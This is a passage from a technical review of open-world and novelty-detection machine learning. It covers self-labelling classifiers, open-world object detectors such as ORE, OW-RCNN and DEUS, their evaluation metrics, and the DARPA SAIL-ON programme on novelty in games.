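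The Extreme Value Machine, a later method that Boult co-developed, replaces the single radius τ with a boundary that depends on how close other classes are. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. For each training example, the method finds the nearest examples of other classes, halves the distance to each, and fits a Weibull distribution (a curve used for extreme values) to these half-distances. The curve gives the probability that a new image at a given distance from the example belongs to the same class. The boundary is therefore tighter around a class with close neighbours than around an isolated one.

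Halving the distance makes two neighbouring classes divide the whole gap between them, which leaves no room for an undiscovered class. Jafarzadeh and colleagues lowered the factor from 0.5 to 0.45 for this reason. They also doubt that open space risk is the main problem for modern networks. When a network scales all its features to the same length, they lie in a bounded region, so the risk is bounded for almost any algorithm. Novel images whose features land among those of a known class are at least as serious a problem, and a tighter boundary around the known examples can't exclude them.

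### What the early tests left out

Boult also co-wrote the 2020 review, in which he and his colleagues reject the tests used for both methods. The learner in those tests received correct labels for all the images of each new class, including images that its detector had mistaken for known classes, which nobody would have labelled in real use. A detector that missed nine raccoon dogs in ten would have left the learner with the same training set as a perfect detector, so detection errors could not cause learning errors in these tests.

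They also object to the tests of the Extreme Value Machine, which used features from a network trained on all 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet and then treated some of those classes as unknown. The network had already learned to separate the "unknown" classes from the rest. The main tests of Nearest Non-Outlier avoided this fault because they used hand-designed image features.

Researchers still commonly test detection and learning separately. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026), classes arrive in batches. Before each batch after the first, the detector must distinguish test images of the classes learned so far from test images of the classes about to arrive. This gives N − 1 measurements of the detector over N batches. The system then learns the new batch from its training set, as in ordinary class-incremental learning, so the detector's errors do not affect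 what it learns.

### A learner that makes its own labels

Jafarzadeh and colleagues built a system whose only new training data are the images it has flagged itself. Two networks with fixed weights turn each image into features. One was trained with labels on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other was trained without labels on photographs of places. The version that did best in most tests then uses an Extreme Value Machine to compute a probability for each class. If "unknown" has the highest probability, the image goes into a buffer called the residual set.

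When the residual set grows beyond 250 images, an algorithm called Finch clusters it by linking images to their nearest neighbours, without a preset number of classes. If Finch finds at least four clusters, the system examines each one. Clusters with fewer than about 20 images stay in the residual set until more arrive.

The system checks the quality of the larger clusters. On validation data with known labels, clusters containing several classes tended to be more spread out, so the researchers trained a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier in this case, to reject clusters based on two measures of spread. Each cluster that passes becomes a new class. The system gives its images an invented label, trains the Extreme Value Machine on them and removes them from the residual set. Higher thresholds would produce better-defined classes but delay learning.

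Ordinary accuracy cannot score such a system, because an invented class has no name to compare with the true one. Jafarzadeh and colleagues therefore proposed the open-world metric:

OWM = (N_KK × Acc + N_UU × B3) / N.

Here N_KK is the number of known images that the system treats as known, and Acc is the share of these that it classifies correctly. N_UU is the number of unknown images that it treats as unknown or assigns to an invented class, and N is the total number of images. B3 measures how well the clusters match the true classes. For each image, precision is the share of its cluster that belongs to the same true class, and recall is the share of its true class that lies in the same cluster. B3 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, each averaged over the images.

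False triggers and missed novelties count toward N but add nothing to the score. Suppose a system sees 50 known and 50 unknown images. It accepts 45 of the known images as known and classifies 40 of them correctly, which contributes 40 points. It flags 30 of the unknown images and clusters them with a B3 of 0.5, which contributes 15. The score is 55/100, or 0.55.

In each test, 5,000 images arrived, half from the 1,000 known ImageNet classes and half from 5, 10, 25 or 50 unknown classes. The table gives the median score over five runs for the last 1,000 images, with the features of the two networks combined.

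| Learner | 5 unknown classes | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.477 | 0.387 | 0.337 | 0.330 |
| Own labels, no quality check | 0.553 | 0.506 | 0.424 | 0.404 |
| Own labels, strict check | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.465 | 0.403 |
| Own labels, looser check | 0.573 | 0.556 | 0.496 | 0.453 |
| Human labels | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.580 | 0.525 |

In every test, learning from invented labels was better than not learning. With the looser check and five unknown classes, the system achieved 39% of the gain that human labels would have brought, and in the other tests it achieved about 65%. The strict check raised the score by 0.04 to 0.05 with up to 25 classes, but with 50 it was no better than having no check.

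Jafarzadeh and colleagues conclude that, with up to 25 unknown classes, systems with a residual set and a quality check outperform simpler ones that cluster and learn flagged images immediately. Their averages don't quite support this. With 25 classes, the best simple system scored 0.471 and the best system with a residual set and quality check scored 0.467. With 50 classes, the simple system's lead was larger, at 0.486 to 0.442. The thresholds may explain the result. If 250 stored images come from 50 classes in roughly equal numbers, each class has about five, so a cluster of more than 20 almost has to mix several classes.

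Some clusters passed the check even though they matched no class in the test. One consisted of tree trunks and another of treetops, whereas ImageNet classifies trees by species. Both are reasonable groups, but the open-world metric counts them as errors. Zhu and colleagues point out that, without further information, an algorithm cannot determine whether to group red flowers with red cars or with yellow flowers. The labelled classes it was trained on give some indication of what counts as a class, and they help more when the new classes resemble them. Similarity to known classes therefore makes new classes harder to detect but easier to group. A raccoon dog, for example, is hard to detect because it looks like a fox, but a network that has learned to distinguish similar mammals is better prepared to group the raccoon dogs it does detect.

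### From a wrong flag to a wrong class

When the detector mistakenly flags images of a known animal as novel, the clustering determines whether they form a second class for that animal or get mixed into the class for a new one. These images often have something in common, such as fog or an odd camera angle, so they may well form their own cluster.

Some systems, like that of Jafarzadeh and colleagues, never train on images they have classified as known, so a novelty they miss merely stays unlearned. Clusters that mix several new species cause the most lasting damage. Jafarzadeh and colleagues note that their system cannot separate two classes once it has merged them.

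The errors then affect the next round of detection, because the system treats every class it has created as known. The following example uses invented numbers and the detector from the earlier purity calculation, which flags 60% of novel photographs and 5% of familiar ones. A first batch of 10,000 photographs contains 3,000 foxes, 6,000 animals of the other three known species and 1,000 raccoon dogs. The detector flags 600 raccoon dogs and 450 familiar animals, including 300 foxes in fog. The classifier labels the other 400 raccoon dogs as foxes but, in this simplified example, correctly names every familiar animal the detector doesn't flag.

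Clustering the 1,050 flagged photographs produces two groups large enough to learn. Class A contains 500 raccoon dogs and 100 foggy foxes. Class B contains 200 foggy foxes and 20 raccoon dogs. The other 230 photographs stay in the buffer.

The second batch repeats the first and adds 200 golden jackals, which are new to the system. Assume the system gives each repeated photograph the class that the original photograph ended up in. It correctly puts 500 raccoon dogs in class A, but it also puts 300 foggy foxes in the two new classes. The original detector would have flagged 120 of the jackals. Class A now covers features of both foxes and raccoon dogs, so suppose half of those 120 fall inside it. The detector flags the other 60, and the remaining 80 jackals pass as foxes, as they would have with the original detector.

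| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 8,550 | 9,050 |
| Flagged as unknown | 1,050 | 290 |
| Wrong class | 400 | 860 |
| All photographs | 10,000 | 10,200 |

The number of animals in a wrong class has more than doubled, even though accuracy has risen from 85.5% to 88.7%. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the update had worked. The detection rate for new species has fallen from 60% to 30%, and only 60 of the 290 flagged photographs (21%) show a species new to the system, compared with 57% in the first batch. The 300 foggy foxes no longer reach the buffer, where a person might have noticed them.

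A person could repair class B by renaming it "fox". Class A would take more work, since someone would have to sort its photographs and retrain the class. If the system had also retrained on its own answers after the first batch, 400 of its 3,100 new "fox" examples, or 13%, would have been raccoon dogs.

### Measurements of the whole loop

*OpenHAIV* (Xiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has since run the complete loop on satellite and aerial images in 189 classes, using a detector, a clustering algorithm and an incremental learner. The system first learned 94 classes from labelled images. It then received unlabelled images from known and unknown classes and had to find and learn the other 95. The three detectors tested scored between 55% and 64% on the novel images. Accuracy was 91% on the first 94 classes, but after the unlabelled session it was between 29% and 51% on all 189, depending on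 the detector and the learner.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the fall to familiar images and other noise in the new classes. Their comparison doesn't include a learner with correct labels for the same 95 classes, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from ordinary forgetting or from having to choose among twice as many classes. Stronger detectors also didn't always lead to higher final accuracy. The strongest detector scored nearly 9 points higher than the weakest on novel images, but using it improved final accuracy by only 1 or 2 points with each learner. A mid-strength detector did comparably well with two of the learners, but with the third, final accuracy dropped from about 50% to 34%.

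Clustering causes errors even when detection is perfect. *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) tests a system in which every incoming image belongs to a new class and the number of new classes is given, so detection errors cannot occur. The system clusters the images, gives each cluster a label, and trains only on images that lie clearly within one cluster. Final accuracy was about 10 points lower on average than with human labels, partly because some labels were wrong and partly because the doubtful images were left out. The loss was much smaller when the network had learned many classes beforehand. In the best case, after 50 labelled classes, accuracy averaged over all the steps fell by only 1.3 points.

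Rakotoarivony also found that the usual way of scoring these systems can hide confusion between old and new classes. After testing, the scorer matches the system's classes to the true ones in whichever way gives the best result. If a system calls every fox "new class 1" and every raccoon dog "fox", the scorer swaps the two names and reports 100% accuracy. Rakotoarivony instead sets the match when the system creates a class and never changes it, so such a swap counts as an error.

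*Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (Dai and Chauhan, 2025) comes closest to measuring false triggers directly. Its system starts with labels for half the classes. The rest appear over five sessions, in unlabelled batches that also contain old classes. The system clusters each batch and fits a normal distribution to each cluster. It then compares every image with these distributions and those stored for the old classes, and reassigns an image to an old class if it fits better there. This re-labelling step serves as a novelty detector, but runs after the clustering.

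Dai and Chauhan ran the system with and without the step. In the table, forgetting is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the classes labelled at the start.

| Image collection | Old and new sorted correctly | Forgetting, with re-labelling | Forgetting, without | Final accuracy, with | Final accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | about 95% | 6.9 | 9.6 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
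| Tiny ImageNet | about 95% | 5.7 | 8.5 | 74.5% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet100 | about 95% | 5.7 | 7.2 | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | about 65% | 6.7 | 13.4 | 66.4% | 63.3% |

Without re-labelling, old images remain in the new classes, and the system forgets more on every collection, twice as much on the birds. Accuracy on the new classes rises slightly, from 56.5% to 59.7% for the birds, because the system assigns doubtful images to new classes more readily. False triggers therefore reduce performance on the old classes, but somebody who tested only the new classes would see an improvement.

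Overall, though, the errors lower final accuracy only slightly, by about 1 point on the three general collections and 3 on the birds. Dai and Chauhan credit the way their system fits each distribution, which gives little weight to outliers. A moderate number of wrong images therefore does limited harm to a class. The system also keeps its feature network fixed during the five sessions, so wrong labels cannot distort the features.

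The gap between results with the system's own labels and results with correct labels is larger where sorting is poor. On ImageNet100, new classes reached 87.0% with the system's own labels and 89.0% with correct ones. On the birds, the figures were 56.5% and 79.7%. Some of the gap on the birds has other causes, since they have only about 30 images per class and the system with correct labels learned everything in two stages instead of six.

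### A strict rule for admitting new classes

One way to limit these errors is to admit fewer inputs. Pisante and Formentin (2026) tried this in *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space*, using requests to a dialogue system. Each class is an intent, meaning a kind of request a user may make. Their system started with 50 known intents and had to discover 50 others in unlabelled text.

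It flags a request as potentially novel only if three conditions hold together:

c < τ_c, σ > τ_σ and ℓ < τ_ℓ.

Here c is the classifier's confidence in its best known intent, σ is the uncertainty of the network's internal encoding of the request, and ℓ is the likelihood of that encoding under a density model of the known intents. The system does not flag a request with an unusual encoding if the classifier is still confident. It clusters the flagged requests and turns a cluster into a new intent only if the cluster is large and dense enough and its average uncertainty is low.

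Over five runs, 74% to 88% of the requests the system treated as novel were novel, but it found only 39% to 61% of all novel requests. Pisante and Formentin chose this balance deliberately, because a missed request may turn up again in another form, whereas a false class stays in the system and affects later rounds. The choice makes less sense where new classes are rare and each example matters.

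The system also leaves a request unassigned when the evidence is inconclusive. When Pisante and Formentin made it assign such requests anyway, both precision on novel requests and the share of novel requests found fell, by about 5 and 14 points respectively. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (Xiong, Lai and Wang, 2026) instead proposes putting ambiguous images into temporary "virtual" categories, so that the network can learn from them without treating them as examples of a known or a new class.

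Strict admission did not guarantee that each new class contained a single intent. On two standard measures of agreement between the discovered clusters and the true intents, Pisante and Formentin's system scored close to zero, about the same as random grouping. They attribute this to the system's strictness, which can account for the many intents it left undiscovered but not for the mixed clusters it admitted. In the best admitted clusters, 91% to 97% of the requests shared one intent. In the more mixed ones, only 19% to 60% did, and the system trained on these as new intents too.

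## Open-world object detection: learning from self-labelled unknowns

An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and names it. Learning from unfamiliar objects is harder for a detector than for an image classifier, because ordinary training teaches it to ignore most of them. Pascal VOC and MS-COCO, two standard collections for training detectors, have labels for 20 and 80 classes. Training treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, including objects from other classes. If a raccoon dog stood behind a labelled fox in the forest camera's training photographs, the detector would learn to treat raccoon dogs as background.

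Much of the research uses Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes boxes that may contain an object of any kind and gives each an "objectness" score. The second assigns each box to a known class or to background. If the first stage proposes no box for a novel object, or the second classifies it as background, the detector outputs nothing for that object, so a novelty test on the output cannot flag it. The second stage can also assign the object to a known class, and earlier tests had found that detectors often do this with high confidence.

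### How ORE labels its own unknowns

In *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021), Joseph, Khan and colleagues defined a task in which a detector marks unfamiliar objects "unknown", a person labels the ones of interest, and the detector learns them without retraining from scratch. Their system, ORE, adds three parts to Faster R-CNN.

The first part creates training labels for unknown objects. In each training image, ORE takes the proposed boxes that do not overlap a labelled object, picks the one with the highest objectness and labels it "unknown", without anyone checking the label.

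The second part, contrastive clustering, separates the classes in the network's features. ORE keeps a prototype p_i for every class, including "unknown", which is a slowly updated average of that class's features. For a box with features f and label c, the loss is

L(f) = D(f, p_c) + Σ_{i≠c} max(0, Δ − D(f, p_i)),

where D is distance and Δ is a margin, set to 10. Suppose a box lies 3 units from its own prototype, 6 from one other and more than 10 from the rest. Its loss is 3 + 4 = 7, and training lowers it by moving the features towards the first prototype and away from the second.

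The third part uses the energy score, which is high when the network's outputs for the known classes are low. ORE fits one Weibull distribution to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects. It marks a new box "unknown" if the box's energy is more probable under the second distribution.

After a person labels some new classes, ORE trains on them. To limit forgetting, it then fine-tunes on a stored set with at least 50 objects from each old and new class.

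### When the self-made label is wrong

Heo, Park and Park (2026) point out in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* that self-made labels often land on part of a known object or on real background. The detector then trains on those labels. Suppose a photograph shows a labelled fox, an unlabelled raccoon dog and a mossy stump, and the first stage gives the stump an objectness of 0.6 and the raccoon dog 0.5. ORE labels the stump "unknown" and leaves the raccoon dog as background, so one mistake produces two wrong training targets. The stump's features also enter the average that forms the "unknown" prototype, which makes later stumps more likely to count as unknown objects. Even a photograph with no unlabelled objects gets an "unknown" label, because ORE always picks the highest-scoring remaining box.

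The open-world classifiers described earlier kept flagged images in a buffer, where a person or a quality check could catch some errors before training. ORE has no such step. Its choice of boxes is also biased. Pershouse, Miller and colleagues (2023) note in *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* that a first stage trained to separate objects from background overfits to the labelled classes and generalizes poorly to others. ORE will therefore tend to assign its "unknown" labels to things that resemble known objects.

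Learning new classes can introduce further errors. The new training images have labels only for those classes, so a fox in one of them has no box, even if the detector has already learned foxes. Pershouse and colleagues warn that the detector may then learn to call foxes background or "unknown", in which case a false trigger directly causes forgetting.

### Unknown recall, wilderness impact and absolute open-set error

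Researchers use three measures of how a detector handles unknown objects. One is unknown recall, the share of unknown objects in the test images that the detector finds and marks "unknown".

Wilderness impact measures how much unknown objects reduce the precision of the known classes, meaning the share of boxes with a known class name that are correct:

WI = P_known / P_mixed − 1.

P_known is the precision on known objects alone, and P_mixed is the precision when the test also includes unknown ones. Joseph and colleagues measure both at the setting where the detector finds 80% of known objects. If precision falls from 90% to 85%, wilderness impact is 0.90/0.85 − 1 = 0.059. A value of zero would mean unknown objects do not reduce precision.

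Absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects that the detector labels as a known class, so it depends on the size of the test set.

Wilderness impact and absolute open-set error don't change when a detector treats an unknown object as background, so a detector can score well on both while finding almost nothing new. None of the three measures counts "unknown" boxes drawn around stumps or shadows, so they don't show what fraction of the flagged boxes contain real unknown objects.

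### ORE's results with and without its energy model

Joseph and colleagues divided the 80 MS-COCO classes into four rounds of 20. After each round, the classes from later rounds served as unknowns. After the first round, ORE had an absolute open-set error of 8,234 and a wilderness impact of 0.022, compared with 13,396 and 0.070 for plain Faster R-CNN. A detector trained with labels for the unknown objects scored 7,080 and 0.020, so ORE seemed to have closed most of the gap. It still made mistakes on difficult views, such as labelling a giraffe as a horse when it was seen from behind. It also flagged a walkman and an external disk drive as unknown after the first round but missed both after the fourth, although neither had become a known class.

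These errors did not affect which new classes the detector learned, because in each round it received labels for the next 20 classes whether or not it had flagged the objects, as in the early tests of open-world recognition. But separating out unknown objects seemed to help later learning. In a related test, a detector learned ten Pascal VOC classes and then ten more. Its final mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy measure for detectors, was 64.6 with the full system and 59.4 without contrastive clustering and the energy model. Joseph and colleagues attribute the gain to less confusion between unknown and known objects.

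The main criticism of ORE, made by Pershouse and colleagues, is that its energy model fits a curve to the energies of unknown objects, which requires labelled examples of those objects that the task assumes nobody has. In the original paper, the researchers did fit the curves on a small validation set containing both known and unknown objects.

Most of ORE's advantage depended on this step. When Joseph and colleagues tested ORE without the energy model, absolute open-set error was 12,064, so the other two parts accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement. Later researchers report ORE's results without the energy model, and therefore without labelled unknowns. Pershouse and colleagues give a wilderness impact of 0.062 after the first round, nearly three times the original value, and an unknown recall of 4.9%.

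### OW-RCNN

Pershouse and colleagues also tried a very simple baseline. They took Faster R-CNN and relabelled every box as "unknown" if its confidence in a known class was below 0.2. Unknown recall was 17.9% after the first round, higher than that of ORE and several later systems. Some of this may come from a better underlying detector, since the baseline was also more accurate than ORE on known classes.

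Their own system, OW-RCNN, makes no "unknown" labels. Its first stage learns to predict how well a box is centred on an object, instead of whether a region is object or background. For a point at distances l, r, t and b from the left, right, top and bottom edges of a labelled box, the target is

centredness = √( min(l, r)/max(l, r) × min(t, b)/max(t, b) ).

One part of OW-RCNN predicts how close a point is to the centre of an object's box. A point in the middle scores 1, and a point a quarter of the way across at mid-height scores about 0.58. This part trains only on points inside labelled boxes, so training never treats an unlabelled object, such as a raccoon dog, as background. Another part predicts how closely a box fits its object, and OW-RCNN combines the two predictions into a new objectness score. It marks a box "unknown" if this score is above 0.69 and its confidence in every known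 class is below 0.05. It also checks less confident known-class predictions against a density model of each class and relabels the improbable ones "unknown".

Recall on unknown objects after the first three rounds was 37.7%, 39.9% and 43.0%. The best earlier system, CAT, had reached 21.8%, 19.2% and 24.4%, so the gain was 16 to 21 points, nearly all of it from the new objectness score.

OW-RCNN's other gains come from a change in how the detector learns new classes. Pershouse and colleagues retrained it each time from a pretrained network, using a larger stored set of 300 examples per class. This change alone raised mAP after the fourth round from 31.0 to 39.4. Adding the new method for finding unknown objects then lowered mAP to 37.3 and raised absolute open-set error in every round. Pershouse and colleagues note that OW-RCNN sometimes marks legs, eyes or patches of noisy background as unknown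 objects, which unknown recall does not penalize.

### The detectors of 2026

Heo and colleagues' system, DEUS, has much higher unknown recall than OW-RCNN, although it still trains on unknowns it labels itself. Earlier energy-based detectors measured only how well a box fitted the known classes, so they could score unknown objects and background similarly. DEUS defines two fixed sets of 64 directions in feature space and computes a score for each set, s_k for known objects and s_u for unknown ones. Training pushes s_u − s_k below −m for labelled objects and above m for self-labelled unknowns, where m is a chosen margin. It also pushes background towards the boundary between known and unknown.

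In the table, mAP covers all 80 classes after the fourth round, and the three figures in the other columns are for the first three rounds. A dash means the source's main comparison omits the measure.

| Detector | Unknown recall, % | Absolute open-set error | Final mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE, with energy model | – | 8,234 / 7,772 / 6,634 | 26.7 |
| ORE, without it | 4.9 / 2.9 / 3.9 | 10,459 / 10,445 / 7,990 | 25.3 |
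| Faster R-CNN with a threshold | 17.9 / 13.9 / 19.2 | 3,925 / 1,515 / 990 | 28.9 |
| OW-RCNN | 37.7 / 39.9 / 43.0 | 6,957 / 2,487 / 1,820 | 37.4 |
| REAL-OW | 25.5 / 26.9 / 29.6 | 2,885 / 3,289 / 711 | 38.7 |
| DEUS | 65.1 / 66.2 / 69.0 | – | 46.0 |

The simple threshold has a lower absolute open-set error than OW-RCNN in all three rounds because relabelling doubtful boxes as "unknown" removes them from the count. A low count may therefore reflect the choice of threshold more than an ability to recognize novelty.

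DEUS's lead over OW-RCNN is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Heo and colleagues reran two earlier systems, but not OW-RCNN, after a bug that had duplicated annotations in the benchmark was fixed. One of the two, PROB, scored 28.3% after the first round, up from the 19.4% originally published. On aerial images, DEUS's recall was 58.1% after the first round but below 30% after the next two.

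Better self-made labels contributed little to DEUS's results. DEUS uses an improved rule that filters out doubtful boxes and adjusts the number of labels. With this rule alone, recall after the first round was 36.8%, compared with 36.3% for the system DEUS was built on. Adding the two sets of directions raised recall to 65.1%. Heo and colleagues also report that adding them made the detector mark more boxes "unknown" and slightly reduced its accuracy on known classes. It is unclear how many of the extra boxes contain no object, since recall doesn't measure this.

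Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REAL-OW*, address a different constraint: a hospital, for example, may not be allowed to keep old images for retraining. Their detector stores none. It adds small trainable modules to a frozen network and makes its "unknown" labels a matter of degree. For a box that matches no labelled object, the training target is

S = exp(−d),

where d measures how far the box's features lie from those of known objects. A box with d = 0.1 gets a target of 0.90, and one with d = 2 gets 0.14, so a doubtful box has less influence than under ORE's all-or-nothing rule. Without this score, unknown recall after the first round fell from 25.5% to 10.8%.

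Unlike an ordinary novelty score, this score falls as distance from the familiar data increases. REAL-OW must first distinguish objects from background, and it uses resemblance to known objects as evidence that something is an object. This puts very unfamiliar objects at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, without stored images, a detector tends to suppress objects whose textures differ greatly from the known classes and to pull other unknown objects towards those classes.

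They call their results state of the art, but their comparison omits OW-RCNN and DEUS, which both have higher recall. To estimate an upper limit, they also trained a similar detector with true labels for the unknown objects. It found only 32.9% of them after the first round and 40.5% after the second. DEUS's higher scores suggest that this limit is specific to their type of network and test conditions.

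### Do open-vocabulary detectors still need a novelty trigger?

An open-vocabulary detector finds objects from text descriptions, so a user can ask for a "raccoon dog" even if no detection label contained that name. Because the detector has no short, fixed list of classes, novelty detection might seem unnecessary.

In *COVD*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 114 unusual concepts in seven groups, such as animals, plants and vessels. LLMDet, an open-vocabulary detector, had an average precision of 54.4% on MS-COCO's everyday objects but only 3.5% to 31.3% on the new groups. The scores are low partly because the researchers used LLMDet itself to screen out concepts that existing detectors already handled well. Still, the test shows that an open-vocabulary detector can do poorly on unusual concepts.

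The gaps seem to be mainly in the link between images and words. LLMDet's visual network already responded to the unfamiliar objects as coherent regions. Its features for the quokka, a small marsupial, were close to those for kangaroos and mice, which look similar, but the detector had not learned to connect the quokka's features with its scientific name. When the researchers froze the visual network and updated only a small part of the text side, average precision on the animal group rose from 5.9% to 87.9%, which strongly supports their explanation.

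Learning still caused forgetting. After the model had learned all seven groups, its precision on the animals had fallen to 50.1%, and its precision on MS-COCO had fallen from 54.4% to 41.7%. Even so, the average result was the best among the methods tested.

In these tests, the new concepts came with names and labelled boxes, so the detector did not have to identify concepts missing from its vocabulary. In use, someone has to supply the right words. If the forest camera's user asks only for foxes, badgers, wild boar and red deer, nothing prompts the detector to report a raccoon dog as something new, even if the detector's visual features represent the animal well. The vision-language model in the earlier ImageNet test had the same weakness, missing about half of the novel objects unless it was given their correct names.

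An open vocabulary therefore leaves fewer objects that count as novel, but a system still needs a way to notice objects that match none of the names it was given. The two kinds of detector could be combined. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest using vision-language models to produce better "unknown" labels for detectors like REAL-OW, though they excluded systems that already do this from their comparison.

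## The DARPA SAIL-ON programme: novelty in games and simulated worlds

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) from 2019 to 2023. The programme studied software agents that have to cope with unannounced changes to the world they act in. The classifiers and object detectors described so far can only measure how unfamiliar an image looks. An agent that plays a game also observes the results of its own actions, so it can detect a change when a move stops working.

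DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, defined novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. DARPA objected that researchers often tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves. It asked for software that would generate novelties neither the agents nor their designers could easily predict.

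*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes three goals for the programme: to find principles for measuring and describing novelty, to build agents that respond well to it, and to test them in several domains. DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to build and run the tests, with a firewall between the two groups. The agent teams saw only a very small set of sample novelties, according to *OpenMIND*, a presentation by one of those teams (Musliner, Pelican and colleagues). The testers kept the evaluation novelties secret.

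The test domains included Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Two others, image recognition and activity recognition, did not require the agent to act. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario from another domain, a military simulation, in which an agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store guarded by missile launchers. When the testers increase the missiles' range, an ordinary agent does not recognize the change and keeps sending aircraft that get shot down.

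### Eight types of novelty

The programme sorted novelties by the part of the world that changes. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built one example of each type in Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Their normal version of the game also contains "air turbulence", which pushes passing objects upwards and counts as another agent.

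| Type | What changes | Example in Angry Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | A pig or block has a new colour. |
| Agents | Things that act towards a goal | A fan appears and blows objects to the right. |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The air turbulence pushes upwards harder. |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | The slingshot stands on the right instead of the left. |
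| Interactions | How things affect one another | Round wooden objects become magnetic. |
| Environment | Conditions independent of any one thing | Gravity pulls upwards. |
| Goals | What other agents aim to do | The air turbulence now pushes objects down. |
| Events | Chains of changes that agents do not directly cause | A storm begins once the first bird is dead. |

The agents faced object novelties in the programme's first phase, the next four types in the second, and the last three in the third. Chadwick and colleagues, whose list has "rules" instead of "environment", warn that types further down the list are more complex but not necessarily harder to detect or adapt to. They add that some novelties fit more than one type.

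Within each type, a novelty can be a new class of thing, a new attribute of a known thing, or a new way of representing things. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives examples from Monopoly. A new kind of building alongside houses and hotels would be a class novelty, and scrambling the order of the spaces on the board would be a representation novelty.

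Changing a property's colour is an attribute novelty, and its effect can depend heavily on which properties change. The two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, are normally both blue. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, each becomes a set of one, and the owner of either one can build on it at once. If both turn lime green, an agent can ignore the change and play as before.

Researchers in the programme also proposed formal theories of novelty. In Langley's theory, as Gamage and colleagues summarize it, a novelty is a transformation of the environment, which may affect space and time, structure, processes or constraints. Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, apply this theory to Angry Birds and class a new floating pig as a structural transformation. A framework by Boult and others separates the world, what an agent can observe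 of it, and the agent's internal state. This distinction matters for detection because a change in the world, such as stronger air turbulence, may not show on the screen until a bird flies through it.

*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) objects that neither theory measures the complexity of the domain in which a novelty appears. It defines complexity as the size and variety of the space of possibilities, and difficulty as the challenge a particular novelty poses within that space. Complexity depends partly on the agent's skills.

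### One trial

A trial is a series of instances, such as games of Monopoly or levels of Angry Birds. The agent trains beforehand on normal instances only. The trial also begins with normal instances, but the agent does not know how many. The testers then introduce a novelty without telling the agent, and the novelty stays for the rest of the trial.

For every instance, the testers record how well the agent did its task and the probability it assigned to the world having changed. A probability above the agent's chosen threshold counts as a detection. The testers compare the agent with a baseline agent that plays the normal game well but has no means of handling novelty.

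Both agents typically do worse after the change. The baseline agent stays at the lower level, while the other agent should adapt and recover its earlier performance, or even exceed it. This recovery is called accommodation. Holder and colleagues found that some agents hardly got worse because their methods did not depend on the details that had changed.

The testers then reset the agent and run more trials with the change at different points. The reset prevents anything learned about one novelty from helping in the next trial. It also means the design does not measure catastrophic forgetting, because the normal game never returns within a trial and an agent can therefore lose its old skills without penalty.

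### Scoring detection and recovery

Pinto and colleagues explain why the usual measures of a classifier don't suit such trials. Suppose an agent reports novelty from the first instance of a trial with 10 normal instances and 90 novel ones. Its accuracy is 90% and its recall is 100%, though it has not detected the change. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on normal and novel instances, is still 50%.

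The programme instead counts correctly detected trials (CDT), in which the agent reports novelty after the change and never before it:

CDT = (trials with a detection after the change and none before) / (all trials).

The false-positive rate (FP) is the share of trials with at least one false trigger. Detection delay is the average number of novel instances before the agent reports the change, counting only correctly detected trials. Gamage and colleagues also count the instance on which the agent reports the change, so their best possible delay is 1 instead of 0.

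Two other measures compare task performance, P, with that of the baseline agent. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI) are

NRP = P_agent,after / P_baseline,before

PTI = P_agent,after / (P_agent,after + P_baseline,after).

An NRP of 1 means the agent does as well after the change as the baseline agent did before it. A PTI above 0.5 means the agent does better than the baseline once both face the novelty. The testers calculate both measures over all instances after the change and over the first 10% of them. They also calculate PTI over the last 10%. An earlier version of NRP, from Pinto and colleagues, has P_baseline,before + P_agent,after in the denominator, so full recovery gives 0.5 rather than 1, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

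Suppose an agent plays ten Monopoly trials. In six, it detects the change after missing it for 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 games. In one it reports novelty too early, and in three it never reports it. CDT is 60%, FP is 10%, and the delay is 18/6 = 3 games. Suppose a baseline agent wins 60% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent being tested wins 45% after it. NRP is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and PTI is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. If the tested agent instead wins 30% of games just after the change and 60% by the end, while the baseline stays at 30%, its PTI rises from 0.50 to 0.67, a sign that it is adapting.

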